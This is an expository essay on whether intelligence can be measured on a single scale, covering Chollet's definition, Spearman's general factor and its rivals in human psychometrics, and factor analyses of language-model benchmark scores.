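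It is often reasonable to infer a person's broader ability from one test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning and could probably have learned many other things. The same inference is less safe for a chess program, which may have got its skill in some other way.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

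Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, concludes that skill and intelligence are different things. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

*I* = average over the chosen tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

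For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is how much the person measuring values solving it. *P* is prior knowledge, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. *E* is experience, the relevant new information it receives during training. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1 that is high when the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles its training examples help little on the test. The sum covers every course of training that brings the system to the required skill, each with its probability *p*.

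Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. To reach the same skill, one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Chollet's formula divides the difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, which gives 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the quick learner and 0.5/1.0 = 0.5 for the slow one. The formula therefore rates the quick learner as five times as intelligent on this task, although both are now equally good at it.

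Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, so a system could be unintelligent by his definition and still be the best available at some step in cancer research. Intelligence as he defines it matters more where the work keeps producing situations that nobody planned for.

Chollet's formula also gives a single number, but someone must first choose the tasks and their values, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of an absolute scale and proposes to measure AI against tasks that matter to humans. He created ARC, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, to put his definition into practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

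### How general people are

A scale of intelligence would at least have a natural fixed point if human intelligence were fully general, but Chollet doubts that it is. He compares it to physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but even the fittest person cannot survive on Venus. Minds have similar limits. People are nearly as good as possible at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

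In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They use the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he isn't good at chess compared with a computer, and that he seems good only because we compare him with other people, who are bad at it. Programs that beat him are no longer hard to write.

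This example shows that human performance in chess has a low ceiling, but it also counts somewhat against their conclusion, because evolution did not prepare anybody for chess and Carlsen learned it anyway. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the broader argument confuses general with *universal* intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, and neither is much evidence of how general people's intelligence is across the problems they actually meet.

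Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. As Chollet notes, that average counts every possible problem equally, but the problems that arise in our universe are a very special selection. The theorem is therefore consistent with one mind being better than another at nearly every problem that ever comes up.

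Their argument from limited resources is more relevant to cancer. A system that uses all its capacity for one task will usually beat a system of the same size that divides it among many, and training on unrelated tasks can make performance worse. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task. But they accept that a general system could contain specialised parts and send each problem to the right one, and might then match the specialist.

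One proposal is to measure AI by how quickly it learns new and useful tasks, but it leaves open what makes a task useful. There would therefore still be no agreed way to rank two systems that learn different things quickly.

### When the choice of weights does no harm

Arbitrary weights don't always change the ranking. Model A, the better programmer, and model B, the better chemist, changed places when chemistry counted double, and sensible people could disagree about whether it should. But suppose a person scores 80 points higher than a mouse on reasoning and 10 points lower on smell. The mouse ranks higher only if smell gets more than 89% of the weight, and nobody would defend that as a measure of general intelligence. So the person ranks higher under every reasonable formula, even though no formula is uniquely correct.

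Bostrom makes this kind of claim with the phrase "any reasonable metric", and it was fair for the AI of 2014. It is much harder to defend for a system that beats people at many tasks and loses at many others. Talk of "human level" is most common for such systems, but they are also the ones for which reasonable weightings are most likely to give different results.

Even where everyone agrees about rank, the higher-ranked system may still fail at a particular task, as the generalist did in the worked example.

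### Whether learning is a single ability

Another reply is that general intelligence causes good performance on many tasks, so it doesn't need to be an average across them. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes these ideas. It defines generality as a model's expected performance over some distribution of tasks. Anyone can calculate this after choosing the distribution, but two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The paper uses "realism" for the further belief that a hidden trait explains the performance, and rejects it as an unnecessary assumption. However, the paper's formula for realism allows the trait to consist of several numbers, so even someone who believes in a hidden trait need not think it has only one dimension.

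The best candidate for a single hidden trait is the ability to learn. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people write software, prove theorems and send probes to other planets, none of which they evolved to do. A natural explanation is that very different tasks involve many of the same problems, and that humans became better at solving those. If each field required its own ability, it would be a strange coincidence that one species acquired all of them.

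Commenters on the LessWrong post made similar points. One observed that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialist. Another suggested that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which isn't clever by itself but produces specialised skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) uses Chollet's definition to reach the compatible view that more efficient learners can pick up a broader range of skills, so more intelligence also means more general intelligence.

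This is a strong reply to the claim that general intelligence is only an artificial composite. But it ranks minds by what they could learn, which may differ from a ranking by what they can do now. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but knows far less. Even if the child learns faster, an adult oncologist is better able to answer questions about a tumour. A ranking by learning ability would support the claim about cancer only if everyone had the same training and enough time to use it. If people are better learners than some model, they might eventually find whatever it finds, but perhaps decades later.

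Generality is also different from human-level performance. Human minds have many built-in specializations for walking, throwing and outwitting other people, and a machine might learn a wide variety of subjects without any of them. Such a machine would be general but still weaker than a person overall. A system below human level could therefore be broad enough to learn cancer biology.

The arbitrary-weighting argument is stronger when abilities are less correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that these correlations are weak. If all abilities rose and fell together, every sensible weighting would rank minds in the same order. If ten abilities were independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds was better at all ten would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%, so for nearly every pair some choice of weights would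 reverse the order. We need test scores, not just a definition of intelligence, to find out where real minds fall between these extremes, and the answer may be different for people and machines.

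## The general factor in human test scores

The best evidence for a single dimension of intelligence comes from people. For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who score above average on one kind of mental test tend to do so on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and rotating shapes in one's head. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) say it may be the most replicated result in psychology, although they doubt that a general ability causes it.

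### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman first described the pattern in *General Intelligence* (Spearman, 1904). He invited the 24 oldest children of a Berkshire village school to his house and tested how small a difference they could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey and two weights. He then compared the results with rankings of the children's cleverness at school and common sense outside it. At an expensive preparatory school, he compared the boys' examination results with their sense of pitch and musical ability. These are the correlations for the boys who took music lessons, where 1 would mean that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated.

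| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, and they fall fairly steadily from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Spearman explained this by proposing that each score mixes one general ability, which he later called *g*, with something specific to that test. If so, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their correlations with *g*, which are called their loadings. Later calculations from this table give classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65. Their product is 0.62, close to the 0.63 that Spearman observed.

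Measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, so Spearman devised a correction for them. He concluded that general intelligence and general sharpness of the senses were practically the same thing. That conclusion has not lasted. It depended on very few children, and two of his corrected correlations were above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He was more careful about what *g* might be, calling it a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

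### How to extract a factor

Factor analysis summarises many correlated scores with fewer variables, called factors. Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We first rescale the tests so that each has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Variance measures how widely scores spread. Then we look for the weighted combination of the four scores that varies most from person to person. We require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the variance just by doubling every weight.

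The four tests are interchangeable here, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The variance of the combination is then

(1/2)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 counts each test paired with itself, and the 12 counts each test paired with each of the other three. The 2.5 is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations, and it is 62.5% of the total variance of 4. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each, so each of their combinations accounts for only 12.5% of the variance.

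This calculation is a principal component analysis, which slightly overstates *g*'s share of the variance because the component includes some of what is peculiar to each test. In Spearman's model, two tests' loadings on *g* multiply to give their correlation. If the correlation is 0.5 and the loadings are equal, each loading is about 0.71 and *g* accounts for 50% of the variance. The two methods' results converge as the number of tests grows. With sixteen tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 8.5 out of 16, or 53% of the total variance.

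Real test scores are fairly close to this. Kovacs and Conway cite estimates that *g* accounts for about 40% or 50% of the variance when large groups take varied tests, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60%. No other single number would summarise people's scores as well.

However, discovering *g* adds nothing to discovering the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway point out that a table of all-positive correlations must mathematically yield a general factor on which every test loads positively.

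If ten abilities are independent, the chance that one person in a random pair is better than the other at all ten is about 0.2%. If the abilities instead all correlate at 0.5 and follow the usual bell curve, the chance for *n* abilities is 2/(*n* + 1), or about 18% for ten. That is about ninety times more likely, which supports the one-dimensional view. But in the other 82% of pairs, each person is better than the other at something.

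### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman's single factor soon proved too simple. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, and more strongly than *g* alone can explain. Spearman had seen a hint of this in his own data, where Latin translation and Latin grammar shared something that French prose and French dictation did not.

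In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing *g* with separate "primary mental abilities". From 56 tests he identified seven: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. At first he treated them as independent, but people who were strong in one tended to be strong in the others. Once he allowed the abilities to correlate, other researchers could extract *g* from those correlations as a general factor one level above the seven abilities.

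John Carroll combined the two views in 1993, after analyzing hundreds of sets of test data. His hierarchy has many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and memory in the middle, and *g* at the top. Most researchers now accept something like it. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reported wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, and *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, also described intelligence as more than *g*.

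Human test scores give mixed support to the one-dimensional view. The most useful single number, *g*, leaves around half of the variance in scores unexplained. Some of that is measurement error, from causes such as luck or a bad night's sleep, but some of it reflects real differences in specific abilities among people with the same *g*.

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, went further than Thurstone in 1983 with his theory of multiple intelligences. Its later version lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising plants, animals and other things in nature). Many teachers like the theory, but researchers who measure intelligence are mostly unconvinced, because scores for the abilities on his list tend to correlate positively. The correlations are clearest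 among language, logic and spatial ability, but even music correlated at 0.63 with classics in the school Spearman studied.

Gardner has better evidence that the abilities can be separated within one person. Damage to one part of the brain can impair someone's spatial ability but not their verbal ability, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. But parts that can fail separately may still vary together across people. The heart and lungs can each fail alone, for example, yet people with strong hearts tend to have good lungs. Gardner may therefore be right that the mind has several distinct parts but wrong to expect people's scores on them to be nearly independent.

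### The same correlations without a general ability

The step from treating *g* as a summary of test scores to treating it as their cause is easy to miss. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes how, in the theory of general intelligence, a factor found by comparing people is interpreted as an ability inside each person. In an example from Kovacs and Conway, if John beats most people at vocabulary, he will probably beat most people at mental rotation too. The correlations between tests support that prediction, but they don't show that John used the same general ability for both.

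If *g* is a single cause, anything that raises it should raise performance on every task that depends on it. But *g* may only summarize the correlations between test scores, in which case a mind could improve greatly in one ability and not at all in another. At least three theories explain the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different mental tests to correlate positively, without a single general ability.

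**Sampling.** Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, argued from 1916 onwards that a general factor could arise from overlap between tests. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws at random on half of them. A person's score is the sum of the 500 elements that the test uses. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, so the expected correlation is

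250 / √(500 × 500) = 0.5

This correlation is the same as in the four-test example, so the first eigenvalue is again 2.5. More generally, if one test draws on a fraction *p* of the elements and another on a fraction *q*, their expected correlation is √(*pq*). A test that draws on more of the elements has a higher loading.

In *A Gaggle of g's* (2025), a defence of Spearman, Tredoux objects that an element which can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson's model still contains *g*, divided into parts. That seems partly right. The total of all the elements behaves like a general ability, but two people can reach the same total with quite different elements and so may be good at different things. Tredoux's other objection is harder to answer. Complex problems require steps in the right order, and recruiting more elements does not by itself provide that order.

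The sampling model fits some facts badly. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although they should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating a string of digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks look almost identical. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* still describes the theory as hard to dismiss, because nobody seems able to build a test that measures exactly one thing.

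A second theory, **mutualism**, is that abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, which in turn make better use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues compare the mind to a lake in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). If lakes with clear water also had more fish and more kinds of plant, biologists would expect the parts of each lake to affect one another, and few would look for a single "lake factor".

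The model borrows its equation from ecology:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the level of one ability, *a*ᵢ is its growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a small share of every other ability.

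Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. When the limits were independent and the abilities did not help one another, the abilities were almost uncorrelated. They then simulated a version of the *g* theory, in which the limits correlated at 0.5 and the abilities still did not help one another. As expected, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data. In the last version, the limits were independent again, but every ability helped every other with a strength of 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted well.

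In this last version, people differ overall because small differences in their average limits spread through the whole system. One person may do well on everything because of an unusually good memory, and another because of a gift for language. A factor analyst would give both a high *g*, although they do not share the same strength. Van der Maas and colleagues also reproduced a hierarchy like Carroll's by making related abilities help one another more than unrelated ones.

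Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's but is more specific about what the tests share. Most mental tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to one kind of task, such as verbal or spatial tasks. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that the shared processes make all tests correlate, while the specialised ones make similar tests correlate more strongly with each other.

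Kovacs and Conway's formula multiplies the chances of meeting each kind of demand, as the softened threshold rule did for planning problems. Suppose one person has a 95% chance of meeting a question's verbal demands and another has a 60% chance. If both have a 95% chance of meeting its executive demands, they answer correctly 90% and 57% of the time. If both have only a 30% chance, they answer correctly about 29% and 18% of the time. Weak executive processes are a bottleneck that hides most of the difference in verbal skill.

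In process overlap theory, *g* is a result of the correlations between test scores, not their cause, much as "general health" summarises the state of many organs. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) argues instead that the theory strengthens *g* theory. The disagreement is partly about whether a few widely shared processes are different enough from a general ability to need another name.

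### Whether g is also a cause

More tests of the usual kind will not settle whether Thomson's or Spearman's model is right. *Measuring mental capacity* finds that the two are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) agrees that correlations cannot separate them but suggests looking at the geometry of the scores. In a factor model with two factors and ten tests, for example, people's expected scores must all lie on a flat two-dimensional surface, whereas a Thomson model with more elements than tests seems to have no such restriction.

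Other evidence counts against the idea that people use one ability for everything. The brain injuries that support Gardner are hard to explain if verbal and spatial tests rely on the same ability. Average scores have also risen unevenly over time. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of abstract reasoning, compared with 2 or 3 points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Someone who believes in *g* can reply that only specific abilities have changed, but this explains the historical gains better than the injuries.

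Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, suspected that it reflected something like the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability at once. He denied that *g* was itself an ability or a mental process. Researchers have looked for such a property in the brain. The quality of the connections between brain regions is a promising candidate, but according to Kovacs and Conway it explains only about 10% of the differences in *g*.

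A common cause may well contribute to the positive correlations among test scores (the positive manifold), along with mental processes that different tests share and abilities that strengthen one another. There is little evidence that a common cause is the whole explanation, and the correlations would look much the same without one.

### General ability and expertise

Whatever its cause, *g* predicts school achievement, job performance and income, among other things, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. The special-section introduction from 2004 adds that measuring specific abilities as well improves long-term forecasts. These findings do not show that the person with the highest *g* would be the best at every job, including running a programme to develop a cancer drug.

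But studies of job performance compare people who already have the job, and nearly all of them have the training for it. Kovacs and Conway illustrate how such a comparison can miss a necessary ability. They describe a puzzle that people can solve only if they can tell red, green and yellow apart. In an ordinary group, differences in colour vision explain almost none of the differences in scores, because nearly everybody sees colour well enough. People who are completely colour-blind have only a one-in-three chance of a right answer, even if they understand the rest of the puzzle.

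The effect of professional training can be hidden in the same way. Among a hundred working pharmacologists, having studied pharmacology doesn't predict who does best, because they all studied it, but differences in *g* may predict a good deal. If we added a hundred equally clever people who had never studied it, training would probably become the best predictor by far. So the link between *g* and job performance is not evidence that *g* can replace training.

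Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which consists largely of acquired knowledge and skill. He thought people build up crystallised intelligence by using their fluid intelligence to learn from experience. Van der Maas and colleagues note that fluid intelligence peaks in early adulthood, while crystallised intelligence tends to keep improving. This fits the fact that people who run drug programmes are seldom in their early twenties.

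Expertise also weakens the correlations that make *g* look so general. Spearman noticed that correlations between subjects were somewhat smaller at Columbia University than at his schools. He attributed this to students choosing the subjects that served their purposes and working hardest at those. He considered this a nuisance and recommended studying schoolchildren, who meet every subject on fairly equal terms. But adult experts have specialised far more than any student. Becoming very good at chess may leave no time to become good at something else, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, and the same must be true of oncology.

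Under the multiplication rule, a brilliant person who lacks the necessary knowledge is likely to fail. Suppose, in an invented example, that a decision in a drug programme requires both sound reasoning and knowledge of how drugs behave in the body. A brilliant outsider with a 95% chance of reasoning well enough but only a 2% chance of knowing enough would have a 1.9% chance of getting the decision right. Even perfect reasoning would raise that only to 2%. An experienced researcher with a 70% chance on each would have a 49% chance.

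The outsider could study, and would probably learn faster than most people. This may be a large part of why *g* predicts job performance, since quick learners get more out of the same training. That is a good reason to admit clever people to medical school, but they still need the training.

### Why g may not carry over to other minds

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it depends on who is in the group. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities and limitations but "would not have *g*", since there would be nobody left to compare the survivor with.

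All of this research has studied people, who have bodies, share a brain design and mostly grow up with language and schooling. Abilities that all of them have, such as recognising a face or remembering what happened a minute ago, contribute little to *g* because it is derived from differences between people's scores. A different kind of mind might completely lack one of these abilities and still excel at the reasoning that human tests emphasise. Similarly, people with longer arms tend to have longer legs, but using that pattern to estimate a kangaroo's arm length from its legs would give a badly wrong answer.

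The rival explanations also lead to different expectations about a general factor in machines. If *g* comes mainly from some property of human nerve cells, there is no reason to expect it in machines. If it arises because abilities help one another develop, something similar could happen in any system that learns many things together, though perhaps between different abilities. If it comes from a bottleneck in attention, a machine without that bottleneck might have a much more uneven profile of abilities, or it might have a different bottleneck.

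AI models could still have a strong general factor, and researchers can look for one in the scores of many models. But that factor would describe how those models differ from one another, and a high score on it would not mean the same thing as a high IQ in a person.

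## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Language models have a general factor too, and in most samples it is stronger than the human one. A model that does well at school arithmetic usually also does well at programming and university-level science questions. This is the best evidence for a one-dimensional view of AI, because it comes from the kind of system people hope will help with cancer.

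Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on twelve tests. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% in people. Ilić and Gignac thought the scores reflected achievement rather than intelligence, because the scores resembled crystallised intelligence and showed little fluid intelligence.

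A year earlier, Burnell and colleagues (2023) had found three factors in a much smaller set of 29 models and 27 tasks. Their statistical model did not fit the data well, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

### How dominant the factor is

Kearns took his data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that accepted freely downloadable models until March 2025. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice question, from spotting sarcasm to naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

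Krakauer's sample is much smaller, but its models are better known. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the total variance.

Zhu's data are the most recent. They come from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026, and they include benchmarks of paid professional work and of multi-step tasks using software tools. Only 96 entries had a score on all twelve benchmarks, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a general factor, from 156 models and ten benchmarks.

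The 72% is not strictly comparable with the other figures, because it leaves out what is specific to each test. But the correlations are strong on average, so most sensible ways of weighting the benchmarks rank models similarly. The objection that any overall score is arbitrary is therefore weaker for these models on these tests than for minds in general.

### How many factors there are

A strong first factor leaves room for others, and researchers disagree about how many. Maimon and colleagues (2026) are at one extreme, with eight.

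| Analysis | Models | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement is about the rule for keeping a factor. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single test has. Horn's parallel analysis, a stricter method, generates many sets of random scores for the same number of models and tests. It keeps a factor only if the factor's eigenvalue is larger than the matching eigenvalue in at least 95% of the random sets.

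Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can give different answers for the same data. When Krakauer analysed six benchmarks, only nine models had complete scores, and the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which is above Kaiser's threshold of 1. But when the scores were shuffled, the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.92 one time in twenty, so parallel analysis rejects the second factor. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a minimum for the total variance explained. With 44 tests and only 60 models, purely random scores would give more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so the eight factors may not correspond to eight distinct abilities.

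In a small sample, a strict rule can instead miss a real but modest factor. In Zhu's data, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to count, but the observed value was 0.91. Kearns used the same method on thousands of models, which made much weaker factors detectable, and kept five.

The size of the first factor also depends partly on how the scores are scaled. Kearns repeated his analysis on the same results after converting the scores with a formula that corrects for lucky guesses and for the way scores flatten out near the top and bottom. The largest three factors then accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, whereas a single factor had accounted for 72% before. When Zhu tried a similar conversion on most of the benchmarks, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%.

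Kearns found three main factors. The first covers counting and simple reading of formulas, the second covers sarcasm and common-sense judgements about causes, and the third covers keeping track of a situation over many steps. They appear in that order as models get larger, with the third mostly confined to the largest. This could reflect three abilities, or one ability that counting requires little of and tracking requires a lot of. A single ability would produce much the same sequence, and factor analysis can split easy and hard tests into separate factors even if both depend on the same ability.

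### A general factor with specific skills beside it

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) wrote down six possible factor structures and tested each against answers to individual questions, whereas the studies so far mostly let the computer search for factors. They used more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard as Kearns, but included all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks, which cover instruction-following, mathematics, science, general knowledge, and two kinds of reasoning.

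The simplest structure had only one general factor. Another had a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on both the general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The specific factors are unrelated to the general factor and to each other.

Each structure's score measures how well it separated right from wrong answers that were not used to fit it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general factor alone scored 0.90 and the bifactor model 0.95. The structure with separate factors also scored 0.95, but it was the worst at reproducing the correlations between questions, because it allows no correlation between benchmarks. So the general factor is needed to explain why models good at one benchmark are good at others, and the specific factors improve predictions about a particular benchmark.

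The specific factors do not correspond neatly to the names of the benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. All six structures underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

Larger models had much higher general scores, but most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size. The main exception was general knowledge, which improved with size by more than the general factor explained. Models that were tuned to follow instructions after their initial training did much better on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark, but tended to do worse on the one specific to a benchmark of loosely structured reasoning problems. Developers can therefore improve some of a model's skills without improving all the others.

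Krakauer looked for specific skills by subtracting the first component from his 19 models' scores and correlating what remained. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. But school arithmetic and graduate science now correlated at −0.80. Krakauer took the negative correlations as evidence of trade-offs, in which improving one ability weakens another.

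That reading is too strong, because the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the component, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero. If one score is above zero, the other four must have a negative sum. When the five benchmarks have equal variance, this makes the average correlation about −1/4, and Krakauer observed −0.24. The two pairs that stayed positive are better evidence, since the subtraction tends to make correlations negative, though nineteen models is a small sample.

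### Building one number from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has to compare models even though few of them have taken the same tests. Once nearly every new model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, developers stop reporting it and move to a harder one. A plain average would therefore penalise the newest models for taking harder tests.

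The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which, by Zhu's count, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows the Rasch curve, so the expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope may differ between benchmarks. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

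Suppose every slope is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on it and model Y scores 88%, which gives them capabilities of 1 and 2. Y also takes a new benchmark and scores 27%, so the new benchmark must have a difficulty of 3. Model Z takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, which gives it a capability of 3. Z is therefore two units ahead of X, even though they never took the same test.

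The calculation relies on the assumption that the same ability matters on both benchmarks. If Y did badly on the new benchmark because it is weak in that subject, the benchmark will look harder than it is and Z will get too much credit. When many models have taken both benchmarks, such errors tend to cancel, unless most of those models share the weakness. But the index still cannot record that a model is unusually good at chemistry for its level, and the fitting procedure treats that strength as error.

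### What a second number adds

Zhu tested how much such an index misses, using the average of a model's standardised scores as a simpler version. Zhu removed one benchmark and predicted models' scores on it from the other eleven, first with the average alone and then with three factors. The factors and the prediction rule were calculated without the models being predicted, so the extra factors could not improve the predictions just by fitting noise in the data.

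For the four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, the average explained 77% of the differences between models and the three factors explained 81%, a reduction of about a sixth in squared error. The 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. The gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, so it was not specific to professional work.

These figures come from linear methods, which predict with a weighted sum. The extra factors made predictions much worse with tree-based methods, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits. Zhu gives the tree-based methods less weight because they were less accurate even with the average alone, and 96 entries is a small sample for such flexible methods. That is reasonable, but the evidence for the extra factors would be stronger if they helped with both kinds of method.

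In Zhu's parallel analysis there is only one factor, but the linear predictions improve with several. Parallel analysis requires stronger evidence, so a specific skill may be too weak to count as a factor in 96 entries and still improve a prediction slightly. For most purposes, the single number gives most of the useful information. But even with three factors, nearly a fifth of the differences in scores remain unexplained, and some of that may reflect skills that matter a great deal to someone with one particular task.

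### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. Foot size could therefore help someone guess a child's vocabulary across that age range, but it would be nearly useless among ten-year-olds.

Release date can make language models' benchmark scores correlate, much as age does with people's test scores. In Krakauer's data, date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate science scores. These shares correspond to correlations with date of about 0.69 and 0.85, so the two benchmarks would correlate at roughly 0.69 × 0.85 = 0.58 even if they had nothing but date in common.

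To remove the trend, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and repeated the analysis on the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance, but all the correlations remained positive, and arithmetic and graduate science still correlated at 0.47. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment lowered the first factor's share of shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That change is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

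Kearns removed the effect of model size instead, since his leaderboard lists each model's number of parameters. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some correlations became slightly negative. He concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size and called it illusory. This seems too strong, because size explained less than half of the differences in the factor, and an average correlation of 0.48 is close to the average for human tests. The general factor also split into three when Kearns converted the scores without using any information about size, so the split is not evidence that size produced the general factor.

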